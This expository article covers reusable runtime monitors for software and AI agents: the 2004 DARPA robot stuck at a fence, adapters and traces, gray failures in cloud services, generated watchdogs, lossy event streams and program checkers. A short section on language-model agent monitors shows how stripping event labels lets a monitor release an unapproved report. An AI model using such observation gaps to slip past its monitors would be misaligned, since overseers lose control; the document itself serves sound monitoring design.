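# Reusable self-monitoring components for software and AI systems: what they need from a host and where they fail

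## What a reusable self-monitoring component is

A reusable self-monitoring component is software that engineers write once and attach to many existing systems to detect when those systems go wrong and sometimes to correct them. The existing system may be a web server, a robot's control program or an agent that runs on a language model. While the system runs, the component compares what happens with a standard for what should happen, and reacts when the two differ. Several research communities build such components and call them runtime monitors, watchdogs or metacognitive modules, among other names. They build them because designers can seldom list in advance every way a complicated system will fail.

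### The robot at the fence

In March 2004 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held a 142-mile race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and none finished. Don Perlis's research group at the University of Maryland has used one of the failures ever since to argue for self-monitoring. *The Metacognitive Loop*, by Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues, describes a robot that drove into a chain-link fence its sensors could not detect and stayed there with its wheels turning.

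They do not name the robot, and the story may merge two vehicles. The closest match in DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) is Bob, a converted Chevrolet Tahoe from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). At mile 1.3, Bob veered off course, went through a fence, tried to return to the road and could not get through the fence again. Caltech describes the fence as barbed wire. In Scientific American's *Robots Come Up Short in the Grand Challenge*, the vehicle with spinning wheels is Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm, which got stuck on a gravel berm six miles further on. The example works for either vehicle, since both tried to keep driving and could not.

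According to Anderson and Perlis, in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, an added module could have noticed the problem if it only knew that the vehicle was supposed to make forward progress and observed that it was not doing so. They define a perturbation as any change, in the world or in the system, that affects performance, and an anomaly as a deviation from expected values or outcomes. The fence was the perturbation, and the sensors missed it. The anomaly was that the vehicle was under power but its position stayed the same, which a module could have detected without knowing the cause.

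Bob's software seems to have had most of what it needed to detect a lack of progress. *System Architectures and Environment Modeling for High-Speed Autonomous Navigation* (Cremean, 2006) describes four behaviours that ran in parallel and scored the same 15 steering commands. One steered for the next waypoint, one kept the vehicle inside the permitted corridor, one avoided obstacles and one guarded against rolling over. An arbiter combined the scores ten times a second. None of the four, as Cremean describes them, compared the vehicle's actual progress with its expected progress. The rollover behaviour already took the vehicle's speed as an input, but the software apparently had no rule that treated a speed near zero as a problem.

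### Four parts

A module that filled this gap would have had four parts. Every monitor has some version of these parts, although the last may be only an alarm.

The component needs *observations*. In the fence example, speed or position readings would be enough if they came from a suitable sensor. A sensor that counts wheel turns would register normal motion while the wheels spin in gravel, but a satellite position fix would show that the vehicle isn't moving.

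It also needs a *standard of correct behaviour*, which here is that the vehicle should be moving forward. That rule alone is too crude even for this race. At mile 6.0 officials paused another entry, a pickup from the team Digital Auto Drive, to let a wrecker pass. A monitor using only that rule would have raised an alarm even though the pickup was right to stand still. Such mistakes determine a monitor's *false-alarm rate*, the share of healthy runs on which it raises an alarm. To keep the rate down, somebody has to supply an exception for official pauses and a limit on how long an unexplained stop may last.

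The monitor compares the observations with the standard and produces a *verdict*, which at any given moment is satisfied, violated or undecided. After half a second without movement, the sensible verdict is undecided.

The fourth part is an *intervention*, something the monitor does to the host after a verdict, such as blocking an action, restarting a component or giving advice. Haidarian and colleagues suggest small random movements for the stuck robot, because even these would have been better than staying put. The race results suggest that choosing an intervention can be much harder than reaching a verdict. Of the 13 vehicles that started, eight came to a halt somewhere on the route, and DARPA's list of causes includes a berm, an embankment, a rock the size of a football and a tangle of wire. A single expectation of forward progress would have flagged all eight, but their remedies had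 much less in common. The Golem Group's vehicle had stopped on a steep hill in gear, with its engine running and too little throttle. The pickup stuck behind its rock also needed more throttle, according to one of its builders. Sandstorm was resting on its underside, and more throttle only melted its tyres.

### Host, monitor, adapter, wrapper

The existing program, model or agent is the *host*, and the component that checks it while it runs is the *monitor*. The *adapter* is the host-specific code that turns the host's events into the monitor's input and the monitor's decisions into actions on the host. An adapter for Bob would have reduced a stream of position fixes to an event such as "no movement for ten seconds", and translated the decision "try a small random movement" into throttle and steering commands.

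A monitor can sit beside its host and read a copy of what the host does. If the host's inputs or outputs must pass through the monitor, the monitor is a *wrapper* and can block them. For example, a wrapper between Bob's arbiter and its throttle could have held back a command before it reached the engine, while a monitor at the side would have detected the command only as it took effect.

The *trace* is the ordered record of events that the monitor receives from a run, and a *property* is a condition that a run either meets or violates. A textbook example comes from the programming language Java. Programs step through a collection of items with an object, the iterator, that offers two operations: `hasNext` reports whether an item remains, and `next` fetches it. The property is that every `next` must directly follow a `hasNext` that returned true. A monitor for it needs four states:

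- It starts in *unknown*. A `hasNext` that returns true moves it to *more*, and one that returns false moves it to *none*.
- A `next` in the state *more* is safe and takes the monitor back to *unknown*.
- A `next` in *unknown* or *none* moves it to *error*.

If a program calls `hasNext`, gets true, and then calls `next` twice, the monitor reports a violation at the second `next`. It does this without any information about the program's purpose.

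Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes, gives verdicts an exact meaning by way of what an observer can know. Write *R(u)* for the set of complete runs that are still possible once the monitor has received the trace *u*. The verdict on a property φ is then

- satisfied, if every run in *R(u)* meets φ;
- violated, if no run in *R(u)* meets φ;
- undecided, if some do and some do not.

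In one of Bollig's examples, a system emits the signal *p* for a while, then emits either *r* or *e* (an error) exactly once, and after that emits only *p* forever. The property is that no error ever occurs. The verdict is undecided while only *p* has arrived, and becomes final when *r* or *e* arrives. The iterator monitor, if it knows nothing about the program beyond the trace, can report a violation but never a final success, because the next call could always violate the property.

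An *expectation* is a less firm standard than a property. It is a stated or learned prediction about the host's behaviour, and a violation counts as an anomaly. A host can violate an expectation without doing anything wrong, as the paused pickup would have.

### Monitoring, testing and proof

Testing runs a system on chosen inputs, usually before anyone relies on it. The week before the race, the vehicles drove a course of about 1.4 miles at a speedway, among fixed and movable obstacles. According to Scientific American, Bob was one of the three that were fastest and made the fewest mistakes, but it then failed after 1.3 miles of desert. A test gives evidence about the situations it includes, and the speedway course probably didn't include a wire fence that a robot had to cross from the wrong side.

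Proof before deployment tries to cover every situation at once. In model checking, the method with which Bollig contrasts monitoring, a program takes a mathematical model *S* of the system and decides whether φ holds on all the model's infinite runs, written *S* ⊨ φ. The result covers far more than any set of tests, but it applies only to the model. Model checking could have found Bob's failure only if the model had included a stretch of desert with an obstacle that the sensors miss, and anyone who had thought of that could have changed the robot. A model can also include runs that never occur in reality, so a proof can fail even when the real system satisfies φ.

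Runtime monitoring, also called runtime verification, checks a system as it runs. It doesn't need a complete model, and it deals with actual conditions. However, it covers only the current run, and it often detects a fault only after the fault has begun to do harm. It mostly complements analysis done in advance. Bollig points out that such analysis normally establishes that a monitor for a given property can exist and is correct.

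### Built in or attached, inside or outside

After its experience in 2004, Caltech gave its next vehicle, Alice, a supervisory controller that changed the system's operation when it detected a fault. *DARPA Technical Paper* (Murray, Burdick and colleagues, 2005) lists the "unseen blocking obstacle" among the failure modes, with the example of a vehicle pushing against a barbed-wire fence that its sensors cannot detect. Alice's controller was a monitor built into the host, designed by the same people as the rest of the vehicle. Cremean explains that it periodically cross-checked the assumptions that each of Alice's components made.

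Alice's self-monitoring was built in, but it still failed in the 2005 race. About half an hour in, power lines disturbed the vehicle's satellite positioning and its position estimate drifted. The supervisory controller allowed a stop for correction, but relied on the same estimator to determine when it was safe to continue. After a few seconds the estimator wrongly signalled that it had recovered, and Alice drove on and toppled a concrete barrier.

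The people who build an attached monitor may never have seen its host. Haidarian and colleagues say that if the host does not exist yet, its designer can plan for the monitor from the start. If the host already exists, the designer has to extract from it the expectations to check and the corrections it can carry out, which they think seldom requires extensive changes to the host. That is believable for Bob, where a speed reading and a few driving commands would have provided much of what the monitor needed. But if a host's designers never wrote down what they expected of it, extracting those expectations could be most of the work of attaching a monitor.

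Attached monitors also differ in how much they can observe. A monitor with *black-box access* receives only the host's inputs and outputs, while one with *white-box access* also receives the host's internal state. On Bob, black-box access would have covered the sensor readings and the steering and throttle commands, and white-box access would have added the scores that each behaviour gave to each command. Bollig instead uses these terms to describe how reliable the available model of the system is.

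### Metacognition, and whose "self" it is

In psychology, metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. Engineers mainly borrow a two-level scheme that psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens published in 1990. The object level does the work, such as learning a list of words, and the meta level holds a model of that work. *Monitoring* is the flow of information up to the meta level, as when the learner judges that they haven't learned a word. *Control* is the flow of instructions back down, as when the learner studies the word again. In *The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems*, Schmill, Oates and colleagues add a ground level of sensing and action below these two and offer the meta level as a "plug-in component" for existing AI systems.

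Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, keep monitoring and control as the two parts of metacognition, but find that work on language models often applies the term loosely to any procedure in which a model reflects on its output and revises it. In the strict sense, a check that a robot is moving is not metacognitive, because it monitors behaviour rather than reasoning. A check is metacognitive when it monitors how the host chooses its actions, for example by detecting that the planner has chosen the same failed manoeuvre five times.

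Although an attached module is separate from its host, Haidarian and colleagues apply the word "self" to the system "as a whole", meaning that host and module together can reason about what the combined system knows, observes and does. A DARPA control vehicle followed each robot in the 2004 race, and anyone riding in it could tell when the robot was stuck. These people were monitoring the robot, but the robot didn't have their knowledge. If a module on board had reached the same conclusion and sent a correction to the throttle, the robot vehicle would have detected and responded to the problem itself, and could fairly have been called "self-monitoring". The term would not describe the module, which may have no check on its own faults.

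### Origins

The idea predates its current names. In the 1970s software engineers worked on self-checking programs, including Brian Randell's recovery blocks, in which a program tests its own result and runs an alternative routine if the test fails. Runtime verification took its name from a 2001 workshop, after early work at NASA's Ames Research Center, and research on self-adaptive software, which reconfigures itself as it runs, developed over the same period. The Maryland group developed its metacognitive loop, a module meant to work with any host, over the 2000s. Much current work concerns language-model agents, whose monitors have to evaluate plans and tool calls in ordinary language.

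### What can be written once

Besides the fence, Anderson and Perlis describe a satellite that received a command to turn towards an object away from Earth, but no command to turn back. Once it had turned, its controllers could not reach it, and it was lost. The remedy follows the same steps as before: observe the time since the last message, expect frequent contact, conclude that something is wrong when the silence has lasted too long, and turn back. A programmer could use the same few lines of code on both machines to compare a reading with a limit, but someone who knew each machine would have to specify the reading, the limit and the corrective action.

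Schmill and colleagues distinguish two goals. *Host generality* is the ability to attach one monitor to many kinds of host, and *anomaly generality* is the ability to handle many kinds of failure with one monitor. A monitor could connect easily to a host but be unable to handle its failures, or handle almost any failure but be tedious to connect. A fully reusable component would need both kinds of generality. Which of the four parts (the observations, the standard, the verdict and the intervention) can a programmer write once for all hosts?

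## What the monitor must be able to observe

The code that compares a reading with a limit is easy to reuse, but hosts differ in the readings they offer. A web server may log every request, while a commercial program without source code may expose little more than its network traffic. Whoever writes the adapter has to choose from the readings the host provides, and that choice limits which failures the monitor can detect, however well the rest of it works.

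### Getting events out of a host

Adapters get events in six main ways, and each leaves something out.

| Method | What it reveals | What it misses | Change to the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading logs and published metrics | Whatever the developers chose to record | Failures they did not foresee | None |
| Instrumentation inside the source or binary | Any chosen point in the program, with its data | Deadlocks and crashes of the thread it runs on | New code inside the host |
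| Tracing from outside | Events that the operating system or language runtime can report, such as messages and process starts | Details below that level; some events may arrive late or never | None, if the runtime supports tracing |
| Callbacks from a framework | Each step that the framework announces | Code that bypasses the framework | Usually a line of configuration |
| A proxy on network or tool calls | Every request and reply that crosses it | Internal state, and calls by any other route | The host must send its calls through the proxy |
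| Reading internal state | Counters, memory use, variables | Effects outside the host | Usually a hook or helper program inside it |

Logs are the easiest source for a monitor to use, but they often contain little information about the failure itself. Lou, Huang and Smith's *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software* (2020) describes an outage of ZooKeeper, a service that other programs use to coordinate their work, in which the faulty process's logs held few clues even after an alert had gone off.

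Instrumentation inside the code can record much more than tracing from outside. Aceto, Attard and colleagues (2024) describe its drawbacks in *Runtime Instrumentation for Reactive Components (Extended Version)*. The monitoring code usually runs on the host's own thread, so a slow monitor slows the host and a faulty one can break it. If the thread deadlocks, the monitor stops too. Programmers also can't add code to a closed-source component, so they can only trace it from outside.

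Tracing from outside interferes less with the host, but the host and tracer are then no longer synchronized, and events can be lost or reordered. Aceto and colleagues call a trace *sound* if it contains all of a component's events so far, in the order they occurred there. Suppose process Q starts process R and then ends. A trace that shows Q ending before it starts R is unsound, and a monitor that checks for activity by dead processes would raise a false alarm. Their tracing algorithm forwards misplaced events to the right place before any monitor reads them, but it assumes that the network doesn't lose messages.

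Callbacks and proxies matter most for agents that run on language models. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes adapters of both types. LangGraph, a framework for building agents as graphs of steps, can call a handler whenever a step starts or ends. It reports calls to the language model only if they go through components that support callbacks, so the monitor misses any calls sent directly to the model's provider. A proxy on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, receives each tool call with its arguments and can hold it back. Neither method reveals what happens inside a remote agent that has taken over part of the task.

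An event that reaches the monitor can also be weaker evidence than it seems. If a model writes that an action has approval, the event is evidence only that the model wrote the sentence. Ferrando's adapter accepts approval only from the function that validates it.

Internal state ranges from a memory counter to the hidden-layer activations of a language model. A monitor needs white-box access to observe most of it.

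### When two runs look the same

How much observation is enough depends on the question that the monitor has to answer, and Ferrando states the dependence exactly. Let τ be the trace of everything that has happened so far, and *obs*(τ) what remains of it after the adapter has dropped some events and simplified others. Let *b*(τ) be the correct answer to the monitor's question, such as "may this report go out?", and let *H* be the set of traces that can occur in a given deployment. The observation is sufficient if, for all τ and τ′ in *H*,

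*obs*(τ) = *obs*(τ′) implies *b*(τ) = *b*(τ′).

An exact monitor for a question is possible if and only if the question has the same answer for any two runs that give the monitor the same observations.

- *Necessary.* Suppose some monitor is right on every trace in *H*. Its answer depends only on what it receives, so it gives the same answer on any two traces that look the same. Both answers are right, so *b* is the same on both traces.
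- *Sufficient.* Suppose the condition holds. For each view *w* that can occur, pick any trace τ in *H* with *obs*(τ) = *w*, and let the monitor answer *b*(τ) whenever it receives *w*. It doesn't matter which trace one picks, because all traces with that view have the same answer. The monitor is therefore right on all of *H*.

The proof establishes that a correct answer exists for every view. It gives no practical method for computing the answer.

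Ferrando's example is an agent that responds to computer incidents. It may send an outside report about an incident only after someone has approved that incident. Consider two runs:

1. approve(A), report(A)
2. approve(A), report(B)

The first run is legitimate and the second is a violation. If the adapter passes on the incident labels, the runs differ at the second event, and a simple monitor can permit one report and block the other. If the adapter strips the labels, the monitor receives "approve, report" in both runs. The condition fails because the same input requires different verdicts. A monitor that permits the report will release an unapproved one in the second run, as Ferrando's did when he erased the label in a test, and one that blocks it will stop a legitimate report in the first. A more sophisticated monitor would not help, because the adapter has already removed the information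 needed to distinguish the runs.

Whether the label matters also depends on *H*. If a deployment handles at most one incident per run and starts a fresh monitor for each, the second run cannot occur and the view without labels is sufficient. The same adapter can therefore be adequate on one host and inadequate on another, so anyone who reuses it has to check the condition again.

Filtering can cause errors even when the dropped events seem unrelated to the rule. Another of Ferrando's rules lets the agent repair a system only if approval came at most six steps earlier, where a step is one event that the monitor receives. Suppose the trace is an approval, six diagnostic readings and then a repair request. The request comes seven steps after the approval, so the monitor should reject it. If a programmer filters out the diagnostic readings as irrelevant, the request comes one step after the approval,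 and the monitor permits it. Checking the sufficiency condition would have revealed the mistake, because after filtering, this run looks the same as one with no diagnostic readings, where the repair should be permitted. A limit in minutes would still work after filtering, provided that each event carried a reliable timestamp.

The monitor doesn't need the credential behind an approval if a trusted function supplies a yes or no. Nor does it need to observe a fault directly if it can observe the consequences. In one of Bollig's examples, a system emits the signal *p* until a hidden error occurs, and two steps after the error it switches to *r* for good. A monitor that receives only these signals can infer the error from the first *r*. The fence in the Mojave was also a detectable fault. In a second system, the output stays *p* after the error, so a monitor that receives only the signals can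 never detect it.

### Gray failure

Operators of ordinary software often encounter this problem in their health checks. A typical check relies on a heartbeat, a short message that a program sends at regular intervals while it runs. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) studies incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud in which such checks kept reporting a healthy system while its users were having problems. It defines a gray failure as one in which at least one application using the system observes that the system is unhealthy, while the system's own failure detector observes that it is healthy.

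In one case, a virtual machine (a simulated computer that a customer rents) lost most of its network traffic soon after Azure migrated it. The manager program responsible for detecting failures kept recording the machine as healthy because the heartbeats didn't cross the broken network connection. A helper program on the physical server collected them through local calls and forwarded them. The manager recorded the machine as down only when the user rebooted it. In Ferrando's terms, a machine with a working network and one without produced the same view.

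Counters inside the virtual machine recorded the drop in traffic that the manager missed, and Huang and colleagues propose that the manager read them. They also suggest probes that imitate what applications do, such as measuring the delay between pairs of servers, but warn that heavy probing can make a degraded system worse. They don't expect the gap to close completely, because a cloud operator can't track how every customer's programs use the service. In their conference talk *Gray Failure*, Li and Huang (2024) still blamed such subtle faults for the major breakdowns in cloud availability.

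Heartbeats detect many of these faults, but late. A program that leaks memory works at first, then slows down for its users, and its heartbeat stops only when it finally crashes.

### Watchdogs generated from the host's own code

The ZooKeeper outage was a gray failure too. Lou and colleagues recount that clients could read data but their writes timed out, while the cluster's leading server still answered the standard health query, "ruok", with "imok". A network problem had blocked the server while it was writing a snapshot of its data and holding a lock that every update needed but the code answering health queries didn't.

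Lou and colleagues concluded that a check should run the same operations as the host, with the host's real data. Writing such checks by hand for a large program is slow, so they built OmegaGen, a tool that generates them from the program's code. It works in five steps:

1. It finds the loops that keep running while the program is in service, and the functions that these loops call.
2. In those functions it marks operations that depend on the environment, such as file and network access, locking and waiting. It ignores arithmetic and assignments, which developers can test in advance.
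3. It deletes nearly everything else, which leaves a much shorter program with the same structure.
4. It inserts hooks into the host that save the current arguments of the marked operations.
5. It runs the short program at intervals alongside the host, with the saved arguments. It reports an error if an operation fails, takes longer than a time limit (four seconds by default) or becomes much slower than usual.

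The watchdog's copy of an operation must not interfere with the original. For example, when the host writes to a file, the watchdog writes to a test file in the same directory, where it should encounter the same disk fault without corrupting real data. For the ZooKeeper fault, the watchdog attempted the same snapshot write, got stuck like the host and reported the failure after about four seconds.

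Lou and colleagues tested the tool by reproducing 22 real failures in six large systems and comparing the watchdogs with four other types of detector. The false-alarm column gives the highest share of checks that were false alarms in any of the six systems.

| Detector | Failures detected, of 22 | Highest false-alarm share |
|---|---|---|
| Generated watchdogs | 20 | 1.2% |
| Script that reads logs and metrics | 11 | 9.6% |
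| Monitor of memory, disk and threads | 9 | 6.3% |
| Observation of replies to clients | 7 | – |
| Probes with artificial requests | 3 | 0% |

The watchdogs' median detection time was 4.2 seconds. They missed two failures, and the script that reads logs and metrics detected both. In one, the faulty operation mostly built a data structure, so OmegaGen hadn't marked it as dependent on the environment. A host's logs can evidently contain information that a much more elaborate monitor lacks.

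The false-alarm rates are per check, but an operator cares about how many false reports arrive in a day. If each check runs once a second, as in the detection experiments, an average watchdog's 1.2% rate produces about 43 false reports an hour. That rate was measured under deliberately difficult conditions, and the watchdogs raised no false alarms in 12 hours of moderate, fault-free work. Adding a second stage that repeats a failed check or runs a developer-written test reduced the highest false-alarm rate to 0.07%, or two or three false reports an hour.

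OmegaGen needs the host's code, modifies the host and reduces its throughput by 5 to 7 per cent. It also needs some knowledge of each system. Eight of the 20 detections depended on host-specific rules, and the six systems had about ten such rules each. OmegaGen mostly misses silent errors, where an operation finishes on time with a wrong result. These made up 15 of the 100 failures that Lou and colleagues examined before building the tool. In one, a web server returned an image when asked for a script. Anyone could have received that reply, but detecting the error required knowing which reply was right. For such errors, Lou's later dissertation presents a separate tool that draws on past failures.

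### Noisy and missing events

The monitor may not receive events as the host sent them. *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?* (Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister, 2021) reports that data from NASA's Mars Science Laboratory rover arrive out of order and that some low-priority messages come days late. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) distinguishes four types of damage: missing events, swapped neighbouring events, events changed into other events, and duplicated events.

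Some verdicts are guaranteed to be correct despite a given type of damage. Kauffman and colleagues call these verdicts *trustworthy*. For example, a monitor might check that no error event ever occurs. If the channel only loses events, it can't create an error, so a monitor that receives one can trust the verdict "violated". But if the monitor receives none, it can't conclude that none occurred. For the iterator rule, that `next` must directly follow a successful `hasNext`, even the verdict "violated" can be wrong, because a correct program appears to break the rule if the channel loses the `hasNext`. Kauffman and colleagues find that monitors can still check many of the most common properties over unreliable channels.

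It helps if the monitor can at least detect that something is missing. In *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019), the components of a system number their messages so that a monitor can distinguish an interval in which nothing happened from one whose messages haven't arrived.

Once it knows where the gaps are, a monitor can consider every way of filling them. Bollig's definition of a verdict still applies, except that the set of possible runs now includes every run that could have produced the damaged trace. Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer (2020), in *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams*, build monitors of this type. One of their examples is the rule that a program must not change a collection while it is still stepping through it, so that a `next` after an `update` is a violation. Suppose the monitor receives

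- *create*, two lost events, *update*, *next*. The last two events break the rule whatever the lost ones were, so the verdict is violated.
- *create*, *next*, *next*, *update*, one lost event. If the lost event was a *next*, the program broke the rule, and if it was another *update*, it didn't. The verdict is undecided.

Such a monitor never reports a false violation if its assumptions about the losses are correct, and Kushwaha and colleagues prove that no other monitor with this guarantee detects more violations. It can still miss some. Kushwaha and colleagues also simulated losses on short random traces for 26 rules about Java programs. When monitoring had a 10 per cent chance of switching off at each event, for three events on average, the monitors detected between 60 and 95 per cent of violations, depending on the rule. With a 30 per cent chance and gaps averaging six events, they detected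 between 15 and 71 per cent. *Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information* (Leucker, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to timed events with imprecise values.

The method also covers lost labels. Kushwaha and colleagues find that when a monitor no longer knows which of several objects an event belongs to, it can still report violations that hold under every possible assignment of events to objects. The same applies to the incident-response monitor without labels. It can't judge a report that follows an approval, but it can flag a report that comes before any approval, because that is a violation whichever incident the report concerns.

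When a monitor cannot observe enough to be certain whether a violation has occurred, it can estimate the probability. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (2013) describes techniques that do this by learning a statistical model of the program's behaviour and using it to fill gaps in the observations. The estimate can only be as good as the model, and a program that has begun to fail may no longer behave as the model predicts.

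Several observers of one host may also contradict each other. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) suggests merging their traces by keeping the events on which all agree and putting a gap wherever two differ. A monitor can then handle the disagreement as missing information.

When a program does several things at once, two events may have no true order. Suppose a rule requires *r* to come before *g*, and the program runs both at the same time on separate threads. The program has broken the rule because nothing ensured that *r* came first. But most monitors read one event at a time, so the adapter has to put the two in some order, and if it puts *r* first, the monitor misses the violation. *Sound Concurrent Traces for Online Monitoring Technical Report* (2024) argues that the monitor should receive a warning when the order of events is arbitrary.

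## What the monitor must know about correct behaviour

A monitor with a complete trace still needs a standard to judge it by, as the example of the web server that sent an image instead of a script showed. That standard can come from five sources, all of which require someone to do some work.

| Source of the standard | Who supplies it | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | The people who decide what the host should do | It omits cases or contains mistakes |
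| Fast check of the answer | A mathematician, once for each task | For many tasks nobody has found one |
| Model of the host | The host's developers | The host changes and the model doesn't |
| Record of normal runs | The host, once someone has judged its runs healthy | Healthy novelty looks wrong, and old faults look normal |
| Statistics of past errors | Whoever labels past outputs as right or wrong | They give an error rate for a group of cases and can't pick out the wrong one |

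### Specifications and hand-written checks

In *Automatic Runtime Consistency Checking and Debugging of Formally Specified Programs*, Sankar (1989) studied how to check automatically whether a running program is consistent with its specification, and how to find the probable cause if it isn't. The method needs a description of the intended behaviour in a formal language. Most programs don't have one, and programmers instead write individual conditions, called assertions, into the code.

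An assertion in a flight program might predict each new longitude from the last two and reject any value that differs from the prediction by more than a threshold *K*. If the last two readings were 10.00 and 10.02 degrees and *K* is 0.01, the assertion accepts anything from 10.03 to 10.05, so a miscalculation of 0.005 degrees can pass. The assertion will also raise a false alarm when the aircraft crosses the 180th meridian, where the longitude jumps from 180 to −180. Whoever writes the assertion has to choose *K* and allow for the jump at the meridian, and the specification may mention neither.

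In *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (1990), Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall tested how well programmers write self-checks. They used eight programs, written by different people from the same specification, that processed simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Twenty-four programmers, three for each program, first wrote checks from the specification alone, then received the code and added more. Leveson and colleagues ran the modified programs and compared the checks with voting, in which several independently written versions compute the same result and a disagreement reveals an error.

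The checks found faults that voting among 28 versions on a million random inputs had missed. Leveson and colleagues attribute this to white-box access, because the checks examined the programs' internal state, whereas voting compares only final results. But the programmers differed greatly in their ability to write effective checks. Some checks that could have detected an error missed it because they were in the wrong place in the code. Checks written from the specification were less effective alone than when combined with checks written after reading the code, which suggests that a monitor written without studying its host will be less effective.

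Many of the checks also reported errors that did not exist. Each of these checks was a new fault that the programmer had added to the program. If the host stops whenever a check fails, a mistaken check makes a correct run fail.

An experiment with flight software had a much better result. *Dynamic assertion testing of flight control software* reports that assertions would detect 87 per cent of the typical errors that the experimenters introduced into a program. The most effective assertions tested values that also gave indirect evidence about other values, so a small set was enough. The two results are hard to compare, because the faults in the 1990 experiment were the original programmers' mistakes. Programmers would probably think to check for errors that an experimenter regards as typical. The experimenters also selected the small set after analysing which errors the assertions detected,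 so it might do worse on new errors.

### Checking an answer faster than computing it

For some tasks the correct answer has a mathematical definition, and a monitor can test an output against it without any knowledge of the program. Suppose a host multiplies two matrices *A* and *B*, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, and returns a matrix *C*. The obvious way to check *C* is to compute *AB* again. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper test:

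1. Choose a vector *r* with *n* entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Compute *Br* and multiply the result by *A*. Separately, compute *Cr*.
3. If *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* differ, report an error. If they agree, repeat with a new *r* or accept.

The test never rejects a correct product, because if *C* = *AB* then *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* are equal for every *r*. If *C* is wrong, the matrix *D* = *AB* − *C* has a nonzero entry *d*<sub>ij</sub>. The test misses the error only if *Dr* is zero in every row. In row *i*, *Dr* equals *d*<sub>ij</sub>*r*<sub>j</sub> plus terms that don't depend on *r*<sub>j</sub>. Changing *r*<sub>j</sub> from 0 to 1 changes this sum by *d*<sub>ij</sub>, so at most one of the two values can make it zero. The chance of missing the error is therefore at most 1/2.

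A small example illustrates the bound. Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the host returns *C*, which has 51 in place of 50. With *r* = (1, 0), *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* are both (19, 43), so the check misses the error, because *r* multiplies the second column by zero. With *r* = (0, 1), *A*(*Br*) is (22, 50) and *Cr* is (22, 51), so the check detects it. Of the four possible vectors, only (0, 1) and (1, 1) detect the error.

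Each further round with a new random vector at least halves the chance of a miss. After 20 rounds, that chance is at most 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

For *n* = 1000, the schoolbook method needs a billion multiplications and 999 million additions. One round of the test needs three matrix-vector products, which take 3 million multiplications and almost as many additions, about 1/333 of the work. Twenty rounds take about 120 million operations, or 6 per cent of the schoolbook total. These figures assume exact arithmetic. If the host rounds its numbers, the two sides may differ slightly even when nothing is wrong, so the programmer has to set a tolerance, and errors smaller than that will pass.

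Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed a general theory of such tests. Let π be a computational problem and π(*x*) the correct output for input *x*. A *program checker* for π is a randomized program *C* that can call the program under test, *P*, but has only black-box access to it. For every *P* that halts on all inputs, every input *I* and every positive whole number *k*, it must meet two conditions:

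- If *P*(*x*) = π(*x*) for every input *x*, then *C* outputs CORRECT on *I* with probability at least 1 − 1/2<sup>k</sup>.
- If *P*(*I*) ≠ π(*I*), then *C* outputs BUGGY on *I* with probability at least 1 − 1/2<sup>k</sup>.

These conditions alone would be easy to meet, because *C* could solve the problem itself and compare the answers. *Fast Checkers for Cryptography* (Kompella and Adleman, 1991) therefore also requires that the checker's running time, not counting its calls to *P*, grow more slowly with input size than the time needed to solve π. This prevents the checker from simply repeating the host's work and any mistake in it.

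The definition allows the checker to output either verdict when *P* is right on *I* but wrong on some other input. CORRECT therefore applies only to the answer on *I*, while BUGGY means that the program has a fault somewhere. An operator who receives BUGGY can't conclude that the answer at hand is wrong. Freivalds' test is better in this respect because it never calls the program and checks only the matrix it is given.

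Other checkers do depend on calls to the program. Kompella and Adleman built one for modular exponentiation, which RSA encryption relies on. The program computes *a*<sup>b</sup> mod *m*, the remainder when *a*<sup>b</sup> is divided by *m*. The checker picks a random *f*, calls the program for *a*<sup>f</sup> and *a*<sup>b+f</sup>, and tests whether the three outputs satisfy *a*<sup>b</sup> · *a*<sup>f</sup> = *a*<sup>b+f</sup> (mod *m*). If the program is right on most exponents but wrong on *b*, they probably won't. But a program that always returns 1 would pass, since 1 · 1 = 1, so the checker first tests whether the program is right on most exponents. It begins with tiny exponents, whose powers it can compute directly, and uses those results to test exponents twice as long, then twice as long again.

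The number of multiplications this takes grows with log log *b*, whereas the fastest method they knew for computing the power grows with log *b*. For a 2,048-bit exponent, log log *b* is 11 and log *b* is 2,048. But the checker saves no multiplications at that size. With *k* = 20, its loops take more than 30,000 multiplications, while computing the power directly takes about 4,000 at most. The checker also makes thousands of calls to the program, which the definition doesn't count. Because the requirement concerns growth, a checker can satisfy it and still be too slow for a real host. Kompella and Adleman show that more efficient checkers, which need only a fixed number of calls, exist in many practical cases.

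They also point out that a checker designed for one program can be reused on any other program that solves the same problem. Freivalds' test works equally well on a textbook routine, a library for graphics chips or a neural network that guesses products. It can also catch hardware faults, because it tests the result of the whole computation. The test is reusable because *C* = *AB* defines the right answer for every program that multiplies matrices, so its author needs no other information about the host. It doesn't work on a program that sorts names, which needs a different checker.

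### Tasks without a known check

Some very hard problems have checkers, so difficulty alone doesn't decide whether a checker exists. According to *Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many* (2015), the problems with checkers include the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory (the class PSPACE) and the hardest that it can solve in exponential time (EXP).

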